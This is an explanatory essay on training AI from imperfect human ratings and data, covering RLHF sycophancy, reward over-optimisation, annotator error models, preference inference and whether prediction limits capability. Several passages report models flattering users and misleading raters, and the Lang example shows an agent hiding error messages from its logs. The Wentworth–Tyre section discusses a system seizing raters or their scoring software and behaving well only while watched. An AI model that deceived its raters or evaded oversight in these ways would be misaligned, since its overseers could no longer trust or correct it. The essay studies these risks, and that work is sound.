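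Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They found milder problems in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, since human judges often lack it too.

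The experiments suggest that the effect depends on whether the reward can reflect whether an answer is correct, since the same kind of training improved accuracy when it could and persuasion when it couldn't. Few developers would hide a story from the reward model on purpose, but a rater who can't follow a long proof is in much the same position as a reward model without the story.

### Users as raters

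Chandna and colleagues accept that models in commercial products have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' feedback rather than on hired annotators' ratings. The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred.

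Under the exponential formula, changing the weight of each signal in the reward can greatly change how often a model flatters. In an invented example, hired raters' judgements take 0.1 points off a flattering reply, while users' approval adds 0.3. If users' approval makes up a tenth of the reward, flattery loses 0.06 points on balance, and at β = 0.05 training cuts the share of flattering replies from 20% to 7%. If users' approval makes up half, flattery gains 0.1 points and training raises the share from 20% to 65%, even though neither group has changed its opinion. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that its own reward changed in this way.

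Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet tested, that ratings are more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a reply that confirms it, while an independent rater might not share the belief. If the conjecture is right, developers who train on users' approval are collecting ratings from the people least likely to notice such errors.

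### A small cost or a catastrophe?

In item 20 of his "List of Lethalities", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made the much stronger claim that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. He argued that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict their errors.

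The evidence on raters and reward models supports the premise about errors, though real reward models predict ratings far from perfectly. The conclusion about extinction concerns a perfect maximiser, which nobody has tested.

People often reply that biased ratings should make a system only slightly worse, because neural networks tolerate noisy labels. That is a good answer to worries about careless raters, but not to Yudkowsky's argument in item 20, which is about mistakes that most raters share. Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers coped only while no wrong label was as common as the right one, and such shared mistakes break that condition. The classifiers were also tested on ordinary digits, and nothing was searching for images that they would misread, whereas RLHF searches for replies that the reward model overrates.

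John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended a version of item 20 in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with Eli Tyre. Tyre doubted that slightly wrong ratings could be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that a reward model can safely be a little off if it is approximately correct everywhere, but he thought that in many situations human ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want.

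If the reward model's score is never wrong by more than c points on any reply, the reply it scores highest is at most 2c points worse than the best reply, because the model can overrate the first by at most c and underrate the second by at most c. A reward model that is accurate only on average gives no such guarantee. Suppose the starting model produces some strange output once in a billion replies, and all other replies score about the same. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, that output makes up half of all replies at the optimum if the reward model overrates it by only 2.1 points. A difference of 2.1 points corresponds to raters preferring that output 89% of the time.

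Actual training would probably not find such an output directly, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. Training could still reach it in steps, if each step made the next more likely. The optimum shows what the reward favours, but how close a system gets to it depends on the training.

Tyre objected that a measure can fail in ordinary cases too. When he was 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and ended up reading lighter books. Page count had been a poor measure of what he wanted all along. The flattery example is similar, since raters see flattering replies every day.

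The harm a bias does can also be very different from its size in the data. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an honest one 55% of the time, but would choose the honest one 90% of the time if they checked the facts. Training then favors the flattering reply by only 0.2 points, but that reply should score 2.2 points (log 9) below the honest one, so the error is 2.4 points. A dataset in which raters look almost indifferent can therefore contain a serious mistake, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not reveal its size.

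One commenter on the dialogue argued that selecting hard for a flawed score can still produce good results. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, and extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, then the highest-scoring options are also extremely good. Another commenter replied that real errors are not independent of what people value. The over-optimisation curves suggest that the favourable case doesn't hold in general, because the gold score would keep rising if it did.

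Wentworth made a more alarming argument about what a capable system would learn to aim for. When high ratings conflict with people's real interests in training, he argued, a system that pursues high ratings gets more reward. Once free to act in the world, such a system might take control of the raters or of the software that records their scores. Tyre replied that raters would heavily penalise such actions in training, and that a system might learn simple aversions, such as not hurting people, before it could understand the rating process. Wentworth answered that a system able to recognise when it was being trained could behave well only because the real raters were watching, and behave differently later.

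The experiments described here don't settle this. Models produced worse text, flattered users and defended wrong answers, which supports Wentworth's claim that optimisation exploits errors in the reward. But the experiments don't show that models come to pursue the ratings themselves, and in Chandna and colleagues' rerun, training on imperfect human preferences improved accuracy. Wentworth also noted that item 20 is conditional. It describes what would happen if a system maximised the ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system.

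By the end, Tyre found the argument plausible but was wary of predictions about systems much more capable than GPT-4. He and Wentworth agreed that the problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything. Tyre suggested it might be enough for raters to have all the information the system has, so that it could never exploit a fact they had missed. Wentworth thought this might make the ratings safe to use, but expected other problems to remain.

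## Can human error be modelled and subtracted?

If developers knew how raters and demonstrators go wrong, they could correct the data before a system learned from it, just as someone whose bathroom scale always reads two kilos high can subtract two kilos. But to find the scale's offset, its owner has to put a known weight on it. Several methods are designed to estimate people's errors without such a reference, from the same data that contains the errors.

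### Estimating reliability from agreement

The best-known method for modelling human error comes from medical records, where observers may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene estimated the true answers and each observer's error rates together in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Suppose five annotators label seven photographs of mushrooms as edible (E) or poisonous (P).

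| Photograph | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | P | E | E | E |
| 2 | P | P | P | E | P | P |
| 3 | E | E | E | E | P | E |
| 4 | P | P | E | P | P | P |
| 5 | E | E | E | P | E | E |
| 6 | P | P | P | P | E | P |
| 7 | P | P | E | E | E | E |

A simplified version of the method gives each annotator a single accuracy. It starts with the majority answers and counts how often each person matches them. Ann and Ben each match on six photographs out of seven, so their odds of being right are 6 to 1. Cal, Dee and Eve each match on five, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1.

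The next step recomputes the answers by multiplying the odds of everyone on each side. On photograph 7, Ann and Ben together have odds of 6 × 6 = 36 for "poisonous", and the other three have odds of 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 15.6 for "edible". The answer switches to "poisonous", at 2.3 to 1. This raises the estimates for Ann and Ben and lowers those for the other three, and after another round the odds of "poisonous" are about 83 to 1. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

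The full method keeps a table for each annotator, called a *confusion matrix*, with the probability of each answer given each true answer. It can therefore learn that someone calls nearly everything poisonous to be safe. The first step is then

P(true answer is k | votes) ∝ π_k · product over annotators of P(annotator's vote | k)

where π_k is the estimated share of items whose true answer is k. The second step re-estimates π_k and the confusion matrices from these probabilities.

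If Ann and Ben really are the careful ones, the method has corrected the majority's mistake. But the votes would look the same if photograph 7 showed an edible species and the same faulty guidebook had misled them both, in which case the method would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A misconception that most annotators share does more damage. Suppose three photographs out of ten show the poisonous lookalike. Ann recognises it, the other four annotators call it edible, and all five label the other seven photographs correctly. Ann matches the majority 70% of the time and the others always match it, so the method estimates her accuracy at 70% and theirs at 100%, when the true figures are the reverse. It therefore gives her labels less weight and assigns a higher probability to the lookalike being edible.

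*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the assumptions that fail here: annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and an annotator's answer depends on the item only through that label. Under the second assumption, a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible one would fool people no more often than any other poisonous mushroom.

An extension called GLAD drops that assumption by allowing some items to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability that an annotator of ability α labels an item correctly as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where a higher β means an easier item. Modelling a misconception requires a negative β, so that able annotators do worse than chance. But with two possible answers, reversing both the true answer and the sign of β leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. If 80% of annotators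 say "edible", the mushroom may be an edible one that is easy to recognise or a poisonous one that fools most people.

The method is still useful when careless or idiosyncratic annotators cause most of the errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification that has been a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing. But people may treat its output as the truth. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video snippets, used the method to obtain "ground truth" labels for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in the videos were. If most annotators mistook quiet concentration for boredom, the labels would contain that mistake, and the method would give the annotators who made it high reliability scores.

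### Goals and flaws in behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what people want from what they do. If it worked despite people's mistakes, a system could learn a person's goal and then pursue it more skilfully than the person does.

A chess player who leaves her queen undefended and loses may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. Watching more of her games would help tell these two apart, because an expert trying to lose would probably lose faster. But it wouldn't rule out the possibility that she wants to lose and is bad at losing in exactly the way that produces these moves.

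Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. For any R, some planner fits, such as one that ignores R and always produces π. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. In statistical terms, the goal is not *identifiable*, meaning no amount of the available data determines it.

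Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the chess player are among the simplest. She may want nothing and make these moves by reflex. She may want to make exactly these moves and be perfectly rational. Or she may want to avoid exactly these moves and always do the worst thing for her goal. Each adds only a line or two to a program that generates her moves, and no explanation can be much shorter than that program.

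Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose the player scores each move by a faulty estimate of her chance of winning and picks the move with the highest score. She would make the same moves if we put a minus sign in front of every score and had her pick the lowest. The program for this second version is almost as short as the first, but it treats losing as her goal, so a system that accepted it would help her lose.

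Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result about opposites for any programming language that can express a minus sign briefly, but they conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue for the conjecture on the grounds that a realistic account must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational.

Yet people do infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One example is the assumption that a person who loses at chess was probably trying to win.

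Information about how someone decides can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but a record of whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob would distinguish them, provided the observer could interpret it correctly.

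In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, raised the difficulty of finding a better way to act than the one a system learns from. He calls the problem "easy" because he assumes the system has unlimited computation and unlimited data about human behaviour. Such a system could predict a person perfectly, including every mistake. To do better than the person, it would also have to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the person's behaviour.

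### Learning the flaws instead of assuming them

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to show why it isn't enough to assume, as is usual, that people choose well apart from random slips. A system that assumes this can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes can correctly infer that the student wanted to finish earlier.

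A known bias can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move doesn't reveal what the person values. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer can infer which reward the person values more only by knowing that the person is an optimist.

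Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias from data. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that made random slips.

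The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, then inferred the rewards that would explain their routes. In one method, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In another, they gave it no known rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

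| Simulated person | Network that assumes perfect planning | Network that learns the bias from known rewards | Exact planner that assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 87% | 87% | 98% |
| Gives in to temptation | 86% | 91% | 96% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 82% | 98% |
| No bias, random slips | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 90% | 72% |

Learning people's biases worked better on average than assuming they were perfect. But most of that advantage came from people who made random slips, which the other methods treated as intentional. For people with a systematic bias and no slips, an exact planner that made the wrong assumption about them beat the network that had learned their bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the network's imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks of 2019, though better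 networks could change that.

The need for an assumption is more lasting. The method without known rewards scored 85% to 86% on average when it started from competent planning, depending on the training schedule, and between −4% and 3% when it didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect this. The experiment also used simulated people with the same bias on every grid. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption for real people, who may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

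### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some rating errors come from missing information rather than poor judgement. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and a person judges the work from a log. The agent can add a short instruction that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean either that everything worked or that an error was hidden.

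Lang and colleagues represent the person's guess by a table of beliefs, which gives the probability of each possible course of events behind each log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 point and a failed one −1, and that the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success. The rater's score for an empty log is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A developer who treats this score as accurate gives a hidden failure 0.8 points and a visible one −1. Training then teaches the agent to hide failures, even though the rater values failure correctly.

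If the developer knows the 90% figure, and knows from other logs that success is worth 1, it can solve for the value of a hidden failure:

(0.8 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.1 = −1

This removes the incentive to hide errors. But the answer depends heavily on the belief model. A developer who thought the rater was 85% sure would get −0.33, and one who thought 95% would get −3. If the value of success were also unknown, one equation would have two unknowns, and the score of 0.8 would fit equally well if hidden failures were worth as much as successes. And if the rater never suspected hidden errors, the score would contain no information about them for a correction to recover.

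A realistic belief table has many such entries. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater may be more suspicious of an empty log in one situation than in another, so the developer can't measure suspicion once and use that figure everywhere. When the developer can show the rater the full log, doing so is safer than modelling what the rater would have guessed without it.

### Correcting preference data

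*BA-DPO*, a September 2026 paper by Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, applies the idea of subtracting bias to chatbot training. The developer first names a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length. The method then assumes that annotator k judges a reply with the feature as if its quality were

r(x, y) + θ_k

where r is the real quality and θ_k is that annotator's bias. It estimates the biases while training the language model, so that the model doesn't have to explain biased choices as differences in quality.

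The paper proves that, if enough annotators have judged the same pairs, the votes determine how much the annotators' biases differ but not their average. Suppose Ann favours bulleted replies by 1.3 points and Ben by 0.7. Those figures could be their biases, if bullets add nothing to quality, or the biases could be 0.3 and −0.3, if bullets are worth a full point. Every vote has the same probability in both cases.

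The choice between them can greatly change the model's output. Under the exponential formula for RLHF, counting that point as quality multiplies the odds of a bulleted reply by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues therefore call the choice "a normative decision". By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model. A developer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names.

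To test the method, the researchers added signatures to replies and simulated 60 annotators who favoured names associated with women and, on average, names associated with Black people. Ordinary direct preference optimisation moved the model from using each kind of name about half the time to using the favoured kind at least 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. However, the starting model was already nearly balanced, so staying close to it gave the right result. With a biased starting model, BA-DPO would have preserved the bias.

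A method built to handle disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. This is expected when most annotators share a bias, because the method then has little disagreement to use.

With 227 real annotators and length as the named feature, ordinary training lengthened replies by 96 tokens in the smaller of two models and 68 in the larger. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase was bias. The researchers therefore also checked whether the trained model's preferences predicted annotators' choices better when the replies differed in length. For the smaller model, BA-DPO reduced this gap in prediction from 0.13 to 0.02 or less. An older length correction removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens but reversed the gap, which suggests that the model had started to favour short replies.

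Correcting for one named feature does not correct for the others. When the researchers corrected for only one of the two biases in the signatures, the other stayed in the model. The older length correction, at its published strength, cut replies to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting marks from 58% in the starting model to 70%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of side effect by training a small Llama model against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty.

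| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The model trained without a length penalty was about as confident and accurate as before training, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models already score confident replies higher, so the model went from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting another. Shorter replies may also have left the model less room to work out an answer, which could lower accuracy even without that shift.

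Tests of a corrected reward model can miss this because they usually score a fixed set of replies, while training changes which replies the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues proved that four starting models can have identical test results yet turn out differently after training: one simply improves, one improves but picks up a new bias, one trades the old bias for a new one, and one gets worse through overcorrection. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every reply.

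Measuring the trained model's own replies can distinguish the four outcomes, but only for the features measured. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed had enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. In twelve cases, trained models improved, but no results were reported for other features.

### What can break the tie?

Verified answers are the closest thing to a known standard for measuring human error. If a laboratory tests the three lookalike photographs, Ann's estimated accuracy rises to 100% and her colleagues' falls to 70%. But the checks have to include the cases people get wrong. If a misconception affects 10% of photographs, a random check of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing it. If it affects 1%, a check needs about 300 photographs to do as well. Checking only the disputed items isn't enough, since people may agree most where they are wrong.

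Laboratory tests can't verify how long an answer should be or which names a chatbot should use, so someone has to state a norm, as Ferrara and colleagues' method requires. They suggest that a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could fix the missing offset instead, but they haven't tried this, and choosing those annotators would also require a standard of what counts as unbiased. The assumption that people are roughly competent at pursuing their goals is another such norm. Success in Shah and colleagues' experiment depended on it, and behaviour alone can't confirm it.

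A developer can also test a model of the raters separately from the ratings it is meant to correct. For the software logs, the developer could show raters empty logs from installations whose outcome is known and ask what they think happened. Sap and colleagues' experiment with tweets was similar, because telling raters the author's dialect showed how much the lack of that information had affected their judgements. The developer then has to assume that raters err in the same way on cases where nobody knows the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for similar logs, but much less so for a long proof or a large program that no rater can follow, because there may be no comparable cases with known answers to test the model on.

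## Does learning to predict people cap a system at their level?

Correcting people's errors takes some outside standard, such as a laboratory test of the mushrooms. Pretraining has no such standard, because a base model learns only to predict what people wrote. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a commentator's post, disputes what it calls a common argument that the smartest of those writers will tend to be a ceiling on the model's capability.

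### The case for a ceiling

The strongest version of the argument starts from the training objective. If Q is the distribution of human text and P is the model's distribution, the average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

H(Q), the entropy of human text, is the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. The KL term is zero only when P equals Q. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore writes exactly as people do, with the same mistakes at the same rates. If it wrote better than people do, its loss would be higher.

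Information theory seems to close off any other route. The *mutual information* I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Suppose half the mushrooms in a batch are poisonous and an annotator labels either kind correctly 80% of the time. Before seeing the label, we are uncertain by one bit. Afterwards we are uncertain by 0.72 bits, so the label carries 0.28 bits about the mushroom. Now let W be the world, X the data people recorded about it, and Y anything a computer produces from X without looking at W again. The *data processing inequality* is

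I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

No program can get more than 0.28 bits about the mushroom from that label, however large it is or however long it runs. By the same reasoning, no amount of training on human text can add information about the world that the text lacks.

The inequality limits a system to the information in the whole dataset, not to what the smartest writer knows. A hundred independent labels carry almost the full bit, so a program that combines them can classify the mushroom more reliably than any single annotator. The inequality also counts information that nobody could extract. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97, so in this sense anyone who knows the number already has all the information about its factors. The same holds for numbers hundreds of digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time. Computation can make such information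 usable, even though it adds none in the inequality's sense.

The question is older than language models. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could do this through variation and selection, the process behind evolution. The machine tries random changes to its play and keeps those that win. The designer has to build in a way to recognise a win, but doesn't need to know which changes will lead to one.

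Ashby's machine learns from the results of games, so his argument doesn't carry over directly to a model that only predicts text. Training such a model also keeps the changes that work, but a change counts as working if it raises the probability the model gives to what people wrote. This training could produce more than human ability only if predicting people's writing requires it.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

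Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning to predict people does not cap a system at their level. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" can pick the two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it. If it knows only that the next number is one of the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on that number is about 3.0. If it can factor, its loss is close to zero. Training therefore rewards the ability to factor even if none of the writers had it.

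Parts of ordinary text are harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody, including the scientists, could have predicted. Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours polishing some texts, while a model has only a fixed number of computing steps to predict each token.

He makes a similar point about errors. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors could play you on stage, errors included, without being as error-prone as you. If so, the human errors in a model's output don't show that the model can't do better.

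Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several readers objected. One pointed out that a fair comparison needs a level of performance for each task. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical human, but nobody does the human task perfectly either, and more intelligent people do it better. Another thought Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of thing the trained model is. The narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level survives these objections. Whether a real model gets that far depends on its design, data and training compute.

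*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a fuller example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars nightly. Johannes Kepler later used his data to work out the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never found. A model trained only on text from before 1602 might have to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. It would do better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction across the sky, whether or not Brahe could.

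This is compatible with the data processing inequality. The information about Mars came from the sky, through Brahe's instruments, so the journal could contain more than its author understood. But it would also contain his systematic errors. If an instrument always read slightly too far east, the best prediction of the next entry would also be slightly too far east, and the journal alone might not reveal the error. A model could surpass Brahe's understanding of Mars and still reproduce his instrument's bias.

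### What a limited learner can extract

The data processing inequality ignores the cost of computation, so it can't measure what training gets out of a dataset. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes this cost. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You can send a program that predicts the data, followed by whatever the program's predictions leave open. The total length is

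|P| + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the one with the smallest total. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to such a learner.

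A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. A million alternating zeros and ones have little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has 500 bits, a million-bit string made from it contains at most 500 bits of information in the classical sense. But a learner who can't work back to the seed can't tell the string from coin flips, so the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits. By this measure, a deterministic program can create information, though here it creates only random information.

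Finzi and colleagues used *cellular automata* to find out when computation also creates structure. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. From the training runs they estimated epiplexity, which is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level, so a model that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of structure.

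| Rule | How a cell updates | How training went | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | loss fell quickly, then stopped | low | low |
| 30 | takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | no progress | low | high |
| 54 | keeps its own value, reversed if either neighbour is on | slow, continuing progress | high | medium |

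Running rule 15 for 48 steps only shifts the row sideways, so a model has little to learn. Rules 30 and 54 are about equally short, but rule 30 produced what looked like noise, while rule 54 produced patterns that a model could partly learn.

A model that has learned more structure doesn't always understand the process better. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct model did better and its epiplexity rose, probably because it was learning a growing collection of moving patterns and how they collide, as a substitute for calculating the intermediate rows. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had found the simple rule.

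### A strategy that the data's source never used

The experiment that comes closest to testing for a ceiling used random sequences made from eight symbols. For each sequence, a program made a table of the probability of every symbol following every other, then generated 512 symbols by looking up the current symbol and picking the next at random according to those probabilities. It printed the table before the sequence but left out the entries for some symbols.

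A model trained on this output can look up the probabilities for the symbols still in the table, but it has to estimate the rest by counting what followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. The program that made the data never did this counting, because it had the full table. Finzi and colleagues found that the models first learned to look up the printed entries and later to estimate the missing ones. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher when the program hid some of the table than when it hid all or none of it, as expected if only the mixed case requires both strategies.

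Finzi and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that training on human text must leave AI at or below human intelligence. It does refute one argument for that view, that a model can learn only the procedures its source used. But the model didn't beat its source at anything. It needed an extra skill because it had less information than the program, which had the whole table and could predict the next symbol at least as well.

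A model can't always learn the missing skill, either. In a harder version of the task, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would for a model that tried every combination of their values.

Predicting human text also requires inferring hidden causes. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model must work out who did it, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first. But a detective story offers shortcuts that the symbol sequences lack. A model might do fairly well by learning that the murderer is seldom the first suspect. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier similarly scored 67% on sentence pairs when given only one sentence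 from each.

Correct inference doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. In the symbol experiment, the hidden table produced the sequence, so a model that infers the table has learned something true. But a superstition may be the cause of a sentence about broken mirrors, and a model that correctly infers this cause has learned only what people say about mirrors.

Finzi and colleagues also tested records of online chess games between people. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the players reached the position, and it gave higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model extracts. After further training, the models trained on the second order were much more accurate than the others at judging which side was ahead, but no better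 at chess puzzles. A model can therefore learn more from the same human games when they are presented in a way that requires it to infer more. The researchers caution that the extra structure may be irrelevant to a particular task.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

The Brahe example assumes that a model that predicts planets' positions well enough will discover how planets move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from different solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

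The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. On five random samples of systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A simple model that was directly given the masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time, so it was possible to pass the test.

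Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. Their top predictions were nearly always legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong yet allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, apparently because the model had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the models learned to recover from small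 errors.

Models that could use the last 100 positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse from the models' internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). These models had learned something like Kepler's method, which is to fit an ellipse and follow it. When the researchers limited a model to the last two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

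The models with longer memory made better predictions, so prediction alone favoured the ellipse. The researchers got the force by restricting the model in a way that made its predictions worse, and they knew which restriction to try because they already knew Newton's law.

Their result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Every planet in their data orbited the same sun, which makes the force easier to learn. And they showed only that the force was present in the model's internal activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model could use it in a new task.

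In the Brahe example, a model could therefore predict the motion of Mars better than Brahe without learning anything that would help it predict how an apple falls. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* acknowledges this difficulty in a note about studies of orbits, and claims only that surpassing people is possible in principle. The experiments don't contradict that claim, but they do show that excellent prediction is weak evidence of deeper understanding, at least when a shallower method predicts just as well.

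### What a model could work out and what it writes

Even a model more capable than the people who wrote its training data would not necessarily write anything better than they do. Suppose a model trains on a school's subtraction homework. Half the children subtract correctly. The other half always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so they write 52 − 37 = 25 instead of 15. To predict the children's answers to new problems, the model has to be able to use both methods. If a child has already made this mistake several times on a page, the best prediction for the next answer repeats it. The model then writes the wrong answer even though it could work out the correct one.

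A reader's comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes two meanings of "GPT", drawing on *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. One is the predictor that training produces, and the other is the simulated text produced by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. The loss-formula argument for a ceiling is right about the sampled text. A perfect predictor of ordinary writers produces text like theirs, and Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess model, proved that plain imitation of this kind can't beat the best expert in the data. Yudkowsky's argument is about what the predictor has to be able to work out.

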